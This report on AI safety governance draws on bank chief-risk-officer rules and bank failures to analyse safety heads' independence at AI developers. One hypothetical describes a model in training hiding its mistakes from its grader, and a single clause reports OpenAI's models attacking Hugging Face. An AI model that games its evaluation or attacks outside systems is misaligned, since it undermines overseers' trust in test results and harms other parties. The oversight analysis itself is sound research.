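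These guidelines may soon apply to far fewer banks. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) predicts that this would free most large institutions to govern risk in the way that suits them best. The Dodd-Frank results give some support to letting banks choose, since forcing one structure on every bank did not visibly help.

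Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without the prior approval of the directors who supervise its executives. Delano's *CSSF fines RBC Investor Services* reported that Luxembourg's regulator fined one bank €120,000 for dismissing its chief risk officer without that approval. According to the regulator, the bank acted to comply once it became aware of the rule, which suggests that it had not known about it. The fine was small for a bank, and a company determined to dismiss someone could decide to accept it.

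The international model is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which says the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of a chief risk officer (CRO). The Financial Stability Institute's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) explains that national authorities apply these principles as they see fit. Bahrain made board approval binding, and the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018) extends it to "other changes to the CRO position". This extension is important because a chief executive who cannot fire an officer may still be able to move the post two levels down.

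The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal data. Under Article 38, the officer reports to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not tell them how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. An employer that wants to dismiss the officer for doing the job can usually give another reason. German law is stricter and allows dismissal only for a serious cause. In the *Leistritz* case, a German company dismissed its officer, saying that it was restructuring and outsourcing the work. German courts did not accept this as a serious cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could keep its stricter rule, as long as the rule did not protect officers who were no longer qualified or did not do the job properly.

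The closest precedent from a technology company is the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2019 order against Facebook, now Meta, which came with a $5 billion penalty. Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors and appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. The committee approves these officers, and only the committee, not chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, can remove them. Zuckerberg and the officers must also certify separately to the FTC that the company is complying, and they risk personal penalties for false certification. This gives the officers a selfish reason to contradict the chief executive, which job security alone does not provide.

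In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, citing an independent assessor who had found gaps in the company's privacy programme. Meta disputed the allegations. Officers whom the chief executive cannot fire may still be overruled or miss problems.

### Reaching the board

A right to speak to the board is less useful if using it looks disloyal. The OCC guidelines address this by requiring risk staff to tell the board or its risk committee about any material risk on which their assessment differs from the chief executive's. They must also report significant cases in which the chief executive is not following the bank's own risk rules. An officer who goes to the board in these cases can then truthfully say that the guidelines required it.

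The directors also need to be people who might act on what they hear. The Federal Reserve requires the risk committee to deal only with risk, and to meet and receive the CRO's reports at least quarterly. The committee's chair cannot have been an officer or employee of the company in the previous three years. Under the Basel principles, a CRO should be able to meet the directors without executives present.

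A company that belongs to a larger group needs a variation on this. Under the US federal rule for foreign banks, published in the eCFR, the chief risk officer (CRO) for the US business reports to a US risk committee and the group's global CRO, not to the head of the US business. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, could copy this by having its safety head report partly to someone at the parent company who isn't responsible for releasing models.

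### Delay, staff and computing

Bank regulators do not give CROs a veto, and the Central Bank of Bahrain goes further by barring a CRO from having "approval authority" over any business line. There is a good reason to withhold this authority, since someone who approves a deal becomes partly responsible for it and will find it harder to criticise afterwards.

A developer could give its safety head the power to stop something but not to authorise it. The safety head might, for example, be able to hold a release for two weeks, after which it would go ahead unless the board extended the hold. OpenAI already lets staff pause a training run for safety reasons when they cannot rule out a serious security breach. Facebook's order is weaker on this point. It requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, but not to get the compliance officers' consent.

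The last of the four questions may matter more for AI than for banking. Bahrain requires a board committee to approve the CRO's budget and pay, and the GDPR requires organisations to give data protection officers the resources they need. A safety head also needs computing power to test models for dangerous abilities, and the same chips could be used to train the next model. A head of research who allocates those chips can weaken a test by giving it too few, without objecting to the test itself.

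The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing AI companies have to a regulator's position on how to organise safety oversight. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Developers who accept that chapter agree to define who oversees, owns and monitors the most serious risks, and who provides assurance that the system for managing them works. They also agree to give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

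The code also describes a safe harbour, an arrangement that regulators will presume is good enough. A committee of the board or another independent body oversees risk. A senior executive such as a CRO monitors it, and that executive must not also be responsible for research or product development. This is very close to the rule that no front line executive may oversee a bank's risk staff. However, a company can try to satisfy the code some other way.

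### What twelve companies wrote down

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked how much of this AI developers had put in their published rules. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 75% for a detailed treatment with minor gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted areas, including governance, but carried different weights within each area. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores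 so that readers could dispute them individually.

The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. Three of the governance criteria bear directly on the safety head's independence:

| Criterion | Highest scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight companies at 0% |
| A risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver 90%; Anthropic 25% | Nine companies at 10% or less |
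| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, at 0% |

OpenAI scored 0% for a risk officer, even though it had a head of safety systems at the time, because Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks. OpenAI's framework gave the work to an advisory panel and to company leaders, not to an officer. The score is therefore a better guide to how secure the job was than to whether anyone was doing it. A company can downgrade a post that is not in its framework, or leave it empty, without changing its published rules.

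The scores also measure whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works, so a good committee and a bad one can score the same. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they did this work, helped G42, one of the higher scorers, with its framework. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 75% on governance but 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may therefore be able to improve governance mostly by adopting what other industries already do, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

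Some companies have become less specific about who reviews their decisions. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might do so. The version that replaced it referred only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer is independent.

### Six developers compared

The table applies the four questions to the most relevant developers. It draws mainly on Stelling and colleagues' account of the 2025 frameworks and adds later public changes. "Undisclosed" means that Stelling and colleagues reported no such rule in the framework and we found no later one. A company may have a rule that it keeps private or has published elsewhere.

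| Developer | Appointment, pay and dismissal | Access to the board | Power to delay a release | Staff and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Undisclosed for the safety head | The Safety and Security Committee can demand reports; private access undisclosed | The advisory panel recommends and the chief executive decides; the board can reverse the decision | Budget undisclosed; safety teams under a vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |
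| Anthropic | Undisclosed | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received risk reports; private access undisclosed | The Responsible Scaling Officer decided with the chief executive (2025 policy) | The officer oversaw "the allocation of sufficient resources" (2025 policy) |
| Google DeepMind | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A corporate governance body approves the safety case | Undisclosed |
| Meta | Undisclosed for AI safety; FTC order covers privacy officers | Undisclosed | Company leaders decide; the safety head's role is undisclosed | Undisclosed |
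| xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Designated senior executives decide; the role of the Chief Responsible AI Officer is unclear | Undisclosed |

The column on dismissal has the least information. A government order prevents Meta's chief executive from firing the people who oversee users' privacy, but no known public rule gives the same protection to the people who assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

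OpenAI's strength is its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could require protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business, which gives him some distance from the people whose decisions he reviews. None of this directly protects the safety head. The chief executive could still replace her after the committee had learned of her objection and stopped a release.

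Anthropic gave its officer more personal authority than any other developer in the table. Under the 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving decisions to train or release models. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this made the officer a decision-maker or someone who checks decision-makers. Anthropic had also blurred the distinction in 2024 by giving the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Bahrain's central bank calls holding two roles in this way "dual hatting" and forbids it for chief risk officers. Anthropic did provide one check by allowing complaints about the officer's conduct to go to members of the board.

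Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company designed to choose a majority of its directors, could in principle protect a safety head better than an ordinary board could. However, the trust's known powers concern directors, policies and risk reports. Unless Anthropic also requires the trust's consent before removing the safety head, the trust can only respond afterwards.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

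A company can change who its safety leaders report to without firing anyone, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems after Johannes Heidecke's resignation, would report to Glaese, according to WIRED. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter post by aidatumpoint that criticises the change. If that is right, two research executives are between the safety head and the chief executive. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

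The reason Chen gave was that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly. Shorter cycles strengthen the case for involving safety staff early. They also strengthen the case against integration, because the executive who has to approve a delay now runs both teams and has more to lose from a delay when releases come faster.

The structure would fail bank standards because an executive responsible for research oversees the staff who assess its risks, which the OCC guidelines prohibit. It also doesn't match the safe harbour in the EU code, unless OpenAI has assigned risk monitoring to another executive. OpenAI may have done so, and the reorganisation alone does not show that it has broken the code.

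### Whether Preparedness still exists

A month later, people were arguing about whether one of those safety teams, OpenAI's Preparedness team, still existed. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and had divided its work by subject among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, summarised the report as saying that biological and cyber risk now had separate owners and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

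OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added OpenAI's reply the next day and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

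The two accounts have more in common than the headlines suggest. In both, senior staff take charge of separate subjects. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team, but that label matters less than whether someone combines their findings. Constantin thought that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain has it, although she may have many other duties.

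Having one group compare results across subjects has practical benefits. If a model is slightly below the danger threshold in both hacking and biology, someone who sees both results may be more worried than either specialist. Separate teams may also come to demand different amounts of evidence before they raise an alarm, and a single team would be more likely to notice the difference.

OpenAI does have a body that could do this. In 2025 it brought "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results, according to a spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But the panel depends on what staff bring to it. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the panel at the time, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It would help to know who chairs the panel now and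 whether that person also works for the head of research.

### Seeing early or being able to refuse

Suppose a model in training begins to hide its mistakes from the software that grades it. A safety researcher who works beside the training staff might hear about this the same afternoon. She could look at the data, suggest a change to the reward, and see within days whether it worked. A separate reviewer might first read about the problem in a report two months later, when the only remedies are to delay the model or add a filter to it. For problems like this one, having safety researchers work within the training team is probably safer, even if the separate reviewer is much more willing to object.

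Now suppose the fix half works. The training staff think the remaining risk is acceptable, a competitor is about to release something similar, and the safety researcher is not sure. Her manager's success depends on the launch, and she helped design the fix, so calling it inadequate would mean criticising her own work. A separate reviewer has neither problem. He can say no without affecting who manages him, his bonus or his friendships at work.

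The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Making a model safer requires working closely with the people who build it, while deciding whether it is safe enough requires some independence from them. OpenAI's critics can accept everything Chen said about early involvement and still object that nobody outside research now makes that decision, unless the advisory panel or the board committee does.

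Placing risk staff close to the business does not guarantee early warning. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London-based investment office. According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, that office had its own CRO and risk management structure, as well as the bank's main CRO and the board's risk committee above it. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told senators that the office had misinformed senior management. The case shows that somebody needs to check what embedded staff report, though one bank's failure cannot show that embedding is worse on average.

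### Two bosses

The usual compromise in banking is to give the officer two bosses. If OpenAI did this, Jain would still report to Glaese, to keep her staff close to the models, but would also report to the Safety and Security Committee. If her testers found a week before a launch that the model helped novices with dangerous biology more than anyone expected, Glaese could still argue that the result was a fluke. But Jain would have a duty to tell the committee about the disagreement, so Glaese could not settle the matter alone.

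How well this works depends on which boss controls Jain's future. If Glaese writes Jain's appraisal, sets her bonus and allocates her computing resources, while the committee only hears from her every three months, then Jain in practice reports only to Glaese. To prevent this, the committee would need to approve Jain's pay and any decision to remove her, as the OCC requires for banks. It should probably also approve changes to her post, since moving a safety head further from the chief executive can weaken her as much as replacing her.

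Timing is harder to fix, because quarterly meetings suit a bank that adjusts its limits a few times a year, but an AI company might finish a training run, test the model and release it between two meetings. Directors would have to be available within days, and the release would have to wait for them. Without a power to delay the release, the board may learn of a problem through the second reporting line only when it is too late to stop the release.

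Giving Jain a second boss also does little for the people who work under her. A tester whose manager wants the launch to succeed can soften a finding before Jain hears about it, so it may be better to divide the work than to give Jain two bosses. The people who train models to behave well could stay in research, while a smaller group with its own head decides which tests are necessary, checks the raw results and judges whether the protections are good enough. That group would need access to models during training, or it would see them too late, as Chen rightly feared.

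Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous biology, so splitting them into two groups could leave both too weak. A separate group would also rely on researchers to explain how the model works. A small developer might reasonably decide that it can support only one team. That reason is much less convincing for a company the size of OpenAI.

The Dodd-Frank rules required dual reporting at banks without any visible drop in risk, so the bank evidence leaves open whether dual reporting is enough. It is still worth trying because it takes little effort and removes one obvious way to silence someone.

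### What is wrong with protecting the officer

Some people in banking object that protection from removal confuses who is in charge. In comments to its central bank, reproduced by Regalert, one bank asked why it should need the central bank's approval to dismiss the heads of certain departments when its board could dismiss the chief executive without it. The bank proposed that the board decide and notify the central bank within five working days, after which the central bank could interview the person to hear their side. The objection is stronger against a regulator's veto than against a board's. If the board is responsible for the company, requiring its consent leaves the decision with the people already responsible.

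Protection from dismissal can also keep a bad safety head in her job. She might be a poor manager, fall behind the technology or misjudge which risks matter. She also has an incentive to be too cautious, because people will blame her for a disaster she allowed but will rarely find out if she delayed a useful model needlessly. If nobody can remove her, she may object to nearly everything, and her colleagues would learn to ignore her warnings, even when they matter.

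This is a good argument against making dismissal impossible, but few of these rules do that. The EU's banking rule requires only that the chief executive persuade the supervising directors first. In *Leistritz*, the Court of Justice similarly refused to let job protection shield an officer who no longer did the work properly. A chief executive with good reasons for a dismissal should be able to explain them to three or four directors. The rule mostly hinders dismissals when the case is weak or the real reason would be embarrassing to state.

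The risk that a protected safety head becomes isolated is harder to address. A chief executive who cannot dismiss her can stop inviting her to meetings, and staff who see her as the board's spy may stop telling her things. Much of the most useful information in an AI company is informal, such as a researcher's remark that a training run looks strange, so she could be more independent than her predecessor but less well informed. Bahrain gives its chief risk officers a right to any information they need, which helps with documents but not with remarks that nobody wrote down. The best remedy may be to keep some of her staff inside the research teams while she reports outside them.

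Finally, the board that is supposed to protect the officer may not be independent itself. Directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, and sometimes for their seats. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Within a week he was returning, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. A board that cannot keep a chief executive out after dismissing him may also be unable to stop him from dismissing a safety officer. This is the best argument for giving the power of consent to people the chief executive cannot easily replace, such as Anthropic's trustees or the directors of OpenAI's foundation. However, OpenAI's board in 2023 was also a nonprofit board and formally had that power.

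The officer can also be captured, as Schuett warns about internal auditors. Someone who has worked with the same executives for ten years may come to share their view of what is normal, and the chief executive would then have no reason to fire her. A single fixed term of perhaps four or five years, with removal only by consent of the board, would limit both capture and entrenchment. The officer would also not depend on reappointment, unlike the members of OpenAI's advisory panel, who serve one-year terms.

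## Short tenures and vacant posts before bank failures

The case for a fixed term assumes that how long a risk officer stays matters. No published study appears to have tested whether a change of chief risk officer (CRO) makes a bank more likely to fail. The closest one links longer CRO tenure to slightly fewer bad loans, but all the banks it covered were still in business. Washington Mutual dismissed its CRO five months before it collapsed, and Silicon Valley Bank's CRO gave up the post about ten months before that bank failed. These well-known cases seem to support the assumption, but CROs often leave healthy banks too.

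### How long risk officers stay

Second Line Advisors (2018), a firm that recruits risk executives, found that chief risk officers at the 50 largest US bank holding companies had an average tenure of 3.54 years, down from 4.10 a year earlier. No newer figure for the same group seems to be public.

The firm did not define tenure, but it almost certainly meant how long current CROs had served so far, since it also reported that 16 of the 50 had held the job for a year or less. The fall in the average also supports this reading. If nobody had left, the average would have risen by a year, to 5.10 years. Replacing 16 typical CROs with newcomers would have lowered it to about 3.6.

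Completed terms could therefore be longer than 3.54 years. If every CRO served exactly seven years, and banks replaced them at different times, the average time served so far would be three and a half years, but only about seven of the 50 CROs would be in their first year. If CROs were equally likely to leave in any year, however long they had served, the same average would imply completed terms of about three and a half years, with about 12 of the 50 in their first year. In fact, 16 were in their first year, so the typical term is probably closer to three or four years than to seven, unless 2018 was an unusual year.

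Many of the reasons CROs leave have little to do with danger. American Banker attributed the shorter tenures to retirements, banks hiring from one another, and the job's expansion from judging loans to judging technology and cyber risk as well. For example, JPMorgan Chase's consumer bank lost its CRO, Amanda Norton, when Wells Fargo recruited her, presumably for reasons unrelated to the consumer bank's own risks. New chief executives also seem to bring in new CROs. Seven of the 50 took the job within 18 months of a change of chief executive, according to Second Line Advisors. Some CROs stay much longer. JPMorgan's main CRO, Ashley Bacon, had held his post since 2013.

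There is less information about how long posts stay empty. Clifford Rossi, a former chief risk officer of Citigroup's consumer lending group, said in ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) that his post had been open for eight months before he joined in 2007. His example shows that long vacancies happen, but it is weak evidence that they are harmless, because the government bailed out Citigroup the following year.

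### Tenure and bad loans

The most direct evidence on tenure comes from *Risk Governance*, Afaneh's doctoral thesis at Brunel University London. He studied 241 listed US commercial banks from 2016 to 2019, a little over half of which had a chief risk officer (CRO). He took each CRO's start year from annual reports and LinkedIn, and compared the CRO's time in post with the share of the bank's loans that had gone bad.

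Each extra year a CRO had been in post was associated with a bad-loan ratio about 0.007 percentage points lower. The average ratio was 0.57%, so ten more years in post would correspond to a ratio of about 0.50%. Banks with longer-serving CROs also held slightly more capital to absorb losses. They were slightly more profitable too, which suggests that they were not simply avoiding risk at the expense of profit.

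The link with bad loans is fragile, however. It was statistically significant in two of Afaneh's four models, but not when he compared each bank with itself over time, the approach best supported by his own statistical test. The estimated effect in that comparison was larger but much less precise, as one might expect with only four years of data, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect. The simple averages give less support for a link. Among banks with a CRO, the average bad-loan ratio was 0.583% where the CRO had served for more than three years and 0.585% where the CRO had served for less.

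Even a firm correlation between short CRO tenure and bad loans would not show which causes the other. An experienced CRO may prevent bad loans, but a bank with many bad loans may also replace its CRO. In Afaneh's models, banks whose CRO held executive rank had more bad loans, although that rank should make a CRO more effective. The increase associated with executive rank was about as large as the decrease associated with 18 years of tenure. Afaneh suggested that riskier banks may appoint more senior CROs, and a similar bias could affect the results on tenure.

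The main weakness of Afaneh's study as evidence about bank failure is its sample. He started from banks that were still active and listed, and he chose calm years between the financial crisis and the pandemic. He also calculated each bank's distance from insolvency, which compares its profits and capital with how much its profits vary. Tenure had no significant association with this measure in three of the four models, and in the fourth, longer tenure was associated with a greater distance from insolvency.

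Afaneh found only one earlier study that touched on CRO tenure. In it, Amoozegar, Pukthuanthong and Walker (2017) included the CRO's years in post in an index of risk management, and found that shareholders and others were less likely to sue banks that scored higher. Because the index combined tenure with pay, rank and other measures, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to tenure.

### Silicon Valley Bank

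The best-documented vacancy before a failure is at Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors. When interest rates were low, the bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023), the bank then missed early signs of danger as rates rose and removed the hedges that would have limited its losses.

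The CRO, Laura Izurieta, joined the bank in 2016. ThinkAdvisor reported from a company filing that in early 2022 the bank began talking to her about leaving. The bank did not say in the filing why she left. She gave up the post on 29 April and moved to an advisory role, which included helping to find her successor. Kim Olson, who had been CRO for the Americas at the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui, started on 27 December. Silicon Valley Bank failed about ten weeks after Olson started, on 10 March 2023.

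Supervisors had found serious problems before she did. In November 2021, the Federal Reserve issued six findings about how the bank managed liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Two required immediate attention. The talks with Izurieta began within a few months, possibly in response to the findings, though no public evidence confirms this.

Izurieta formally had some of the protection that bank regulators recommend. Prakash (2023) reported in *Silicon Valley Bank had no official chief risk officer for 8 months* that the board's risk committee was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the CRO. However, in a letter to the board dated 31 May 2022, which became public after the failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2023) wrote that the committee had not held private sessions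 with the CRO and relied heavily on the chief executive to assess her performance. He may therefore have had more say over her future than the directors did.

The same letter criticised the risk staff for either lacking authority or not using it effectively. If they lacked authority, a better CRO might have achieved no more than Izurieta did, but if they had it and did not use it, replacing her was reasonable.

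The risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Rossi took this as a sign of panic, although the directors may also have been doing work a CRO would normally do. They were not well prepared for that work. Wenger, Vu and Zagoroff, in *Corporate Governance, Board Oversight & the 2023 Banking Crisis*, found that none of the bank's directors had been a CRO or worked in a similar role.

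In August 2022, supervisors rated the bank's governance and controls deficient. By 1 December, clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of their total balances. On 8 March 2023, the bank sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion to raise cash. Customers then tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank two days after the sale.

The vacancy cannot explain the bond purchases, most of which the bank made while Izurieta was CRO. It could explain part of the bank's slow response to rising rates. A CRO might have argued for keeping the hedges, or for raising capital before customers became nervous. Rossi thought that without one, people on the business side had "much more of a voice" in committee meetings than they should have. That is plausible, but he was not at those meetings.

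It is in dispute whether Izurieta had objected to anything. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, had sued 17 former officers and directors, including her, for mismanaging interest-rate and liquidity risk. Her lawyers called it "outrageous" to include her and said she had given sound advice. A judge allowed the case to go ahead in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure*, 2025). The Federal Reserve has also hired an outside party to review the failure again (Texas Bankers Association, *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted*, 2026). Evidence from the lawsuit could show what she told the board, and therefore how much her departure should have worried outsiders.

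### Five other failures

Risk officers also left or lost their posts before five other prominent failures. Three of these officers later gave public evidence: Paul Moore of the British bank HBOS to a parliamentary committee in 2009, Ronald Cathcart of Washington Mutual to a US Senate subcommittee in 2010, and Michael Roseman of the brokerage MF Global to a House subcommittee in 2012. The other two failures were Lehman Brothers, whose collapse a court-appointed examiner investigated, and Credit Suisse, which published a law firm's report on the losses that preceded its chief risk officer's exit.

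| Firm | What the officer had objected to | Who decided on the exit | Time until failure or rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | Moore: rapid growth and pressure to sell | The chief executive dismissed him (late 2004) | Almost four years |
| Washington Mutual | Cathcart: the growing risk from its mortgages | The chief executive dismissed him (April 2008) | Five months |
| MF Global | Roseman: large bets on European government bonds | The firm replaced him (early 2011) | About nine months |
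| Lehman Brothers | Madelyn Antoncic: increasing risk, including in corporate lending | Senior executives moved her to government relations (2007) | About a year |
| Credit Suisse | Lara Warner: no known objection | The bank removed her after heavy losses (April 2021) | Almost two years |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Izurieta: disputed | The bank opened talks with her (early 2022) | Just over ten months from leaving the post |

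Moore's case is the most famous and one of the harder ones to interpret. He was head of regulatory risk, one rank below the executive in charge of all risk. He said the bank dismissed him for his warnings and replaced him with a sales manager who had no experience in risk. The bank denied dismissing him for that reason, citing a review by its auditor, KPMG. Many of his concerns were about how staff sold products to ordinary customers, whereas the largest losses came from lending to companies, especially in property. He may have been right about the culture behind both the sales practices and the lending, but the bank might still have failed if it had acted only on his specific complaints.

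At Washington Mutual, most of the damage was done before Cathcart left. The bank had spent years making mortgages to people who were unlikely to repay them, and keeping him for another five months would not have fixed those loans. He testified that management had excluded him from important meetings as conditions worsened. His predecessor, James Vanasek, said he too had tried to limit risky lending, with little success. Anyone looking only at Cathcart's dismissal would have been warned too late to do much about the loans.

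MF Global's bets kept growing after Roseman lost his post, eventually exceeding $6 billion. His successor said he had been comfortable with them at first. Roseman had lost much of the argument before he left, because the board had already approved larger positions.

At Credit Suisse, by contrast, Warner left because of a disaster that had already happened. The bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed from it, collapsed in March 2021, and she left the next month. An interim officer filled in until early 2022, so the bank also had a vacancy by the definition used here. Warner's exit came before a second disaster too, but the public already knew about the first from the size of the loss.

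### The banks that nobody writes about

People remember these six departures because the firms failed. To find out whether such departures are a warning sign, a study would also need to include departures that no failure followed and failures at firms where the CRO had stayed in the post.

Many banks change their chief risk officer (CRO) and don't fail. In 2018, about a third of the 50 largest US bank holding companies had a CRO who had started within the past year, and none of the 50 failed in the next four years. Treating every change of CRO as a warning of failure would have produced about 16 false alarms that year. A CRO's exit may be more informative if the CRO had objected to something or the bank had no successor ready, but no one seems to have counted how often such exits happen at healthy banks.

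Failures and scandals also occur under risk officers who stay. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in September 2008, its CRO had been in the post since 2004. Silicon Valley Bank built up its dangerous bond holdings under a CRO who had been with the bank for years. At Wells Fargo, staff opened fake accounts on a large scale even though the division responsible had its own CRO. A regulator fined her $10 million over the scandal in January 2025, according to Kutler (2025).

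A vacant chief risk officer (CRO) post is not necessarily dangerous. In a 2026 survey, 54% of banks had a CRO, according to Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer*. In Afaneh's sample, banks without one had no more bad loans than banks with one. But most banks without a CRO are small and have given the work to other staff. A large bank that loses a CRO it depends on may have no one else ready to do the job. Prakash noted that when Silicon Valley Bank failed, it was still unclear how the bank had managed its risks during the vacancy. Outsiders should probably worry less about the vacancy than about whether a capable person has taken over the CRO's duties, with the same access to the board.

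Afaneh collected CROs' starting dates by hand. A researcher could run a better test by doing the same for banks that failed and comparing them with similar banks that survived. But few banks large enough to have a CRO fail outside a crisis, so most of the failures would come from 2008 to 2011, and the result might reflect that crisis more than a general pattern among risk officers.

### Three explanations for an exit before a failure

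Even if risk officers tend to leave before banks fail, the pattern could have at least three causes, each with different implications for how to treat a risk officer.

The risk officer's departure may have removed a restraint on the firm. If so, we would expect the firm to take more risk afterward or drop a safeguard the officer had defended. MF Global fits this explanation best, because its positions grew under a more accommodating successor. Silicon Valley Bank's removal of its hedges might also fit, if Izurieta would have opposed it. If this explanation is right, making risk officers harder to dismiss could prevent some failures.

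The exit may instead have revealed a conflict that the officer was already losing. Management would have taken the same risks if the officer had stayed, but outsiders could have learned from the departure that someone well informed thought those risks were too high. Lehman fits this explanation, and Washington Mutual probably does too. Lehman's executives had exceeded the firm's risk limits while Antoncic was CRO, so moving her to another job removed little restraint. In such cases, protecting the officer from dismissal would help only if the officer could also delay decisions or if directors were willing to act.

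Existing trouble may also have caused the exit. A board that discovers large losses or receives bad findings from supervisors has good reason to replace its CRO, as Credit Suisse did. This is the most likely explanation for Izurieta's exit on the public evidence, since the supervisors' findings came first and the bank opened the talks. Protecting the officer in such a case could make things worse.

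The explanations can overlap. A bank in trouble may dismiss a CRO partly because she missed the danger and partly because her warnings are now embarrassing, and then take more risk while the post is empty. The departure date does little to distinguish the explanations. It helps more to know whether the officer had objected, who first suggested that she leave, and what happened to the disputed risk afterwards.

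### When replacing executives helps

If trouble sometimes causes departures, some departures should be followed by improvement. Palvia (2008), in *Management Turnover, Regulatory Oversight, and Performance*, looked for such improvement in about 3,800 nationally chartered US banks from 1986 to 1994. As an economist at a bank supervisory agency, he could see the confidential ratings that examiners gave each bank's management, from 1 (best) to 5. He recorded whether any of the bank's three most senior officers had changed during the year.

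Officers changed in 27% of the yearly observations, and more often after bad ratings. Among banks in similar financial condition, a rating one point worse raised the odds of a change by about 17%, and a recent downgrade raised them by another 27%. At downgraded banks, officers were more likely to leave in the year of the examination or the year after than in the year before, which suggests that the ratings led to the departures.

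Palvia then compared the turnover that ratings alone would predict at each bank with the bank's later profits. Where the ratings predicted more turnover, profits were higher in each of the next four years, after allowing for the bank's current condition. When a management rating worsened from 2 to 3, the predicted increase in turnover was associated with annual profits higher by about 0.11% of assets after one year and 0.17% after two. These are substantial differences, since average profits were only 0.64% of assets. Palvia concluded that supervisors were helping to force out managers who performed badly.

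The study supports that conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. In the second step, Palvia used the turnover predicted from the ratings rather than actual departures. But a bad rating can also improve a bank without a change of managers, for example if examiners make it stop a careless kind of lending, and the method would count that improvement as an effect of turnover. Banks that failed or merged also dropped out of the data for later years, although Palvia argued that this could have had little effect on the one-year result.

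The study also covered banks with assets of $100 million or less, and counted chief executives, presidents and senior lending officers, not CROs. Replacing a reckless head of lending differs from replacing the person who objected to the loans. Higher profits also do not necessarily mean a bank is safer. Still, the study makes it plausible that a departure can be a sign of recovery, particularly when an outside supervisor has found fault with the managers and the bank replaces them quickly. Silicon Valley Bank hired an experienced CRO from a much larger bank, but took eight months to do so.

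## Departures from safety posts at AI developers, 2020 to 2026

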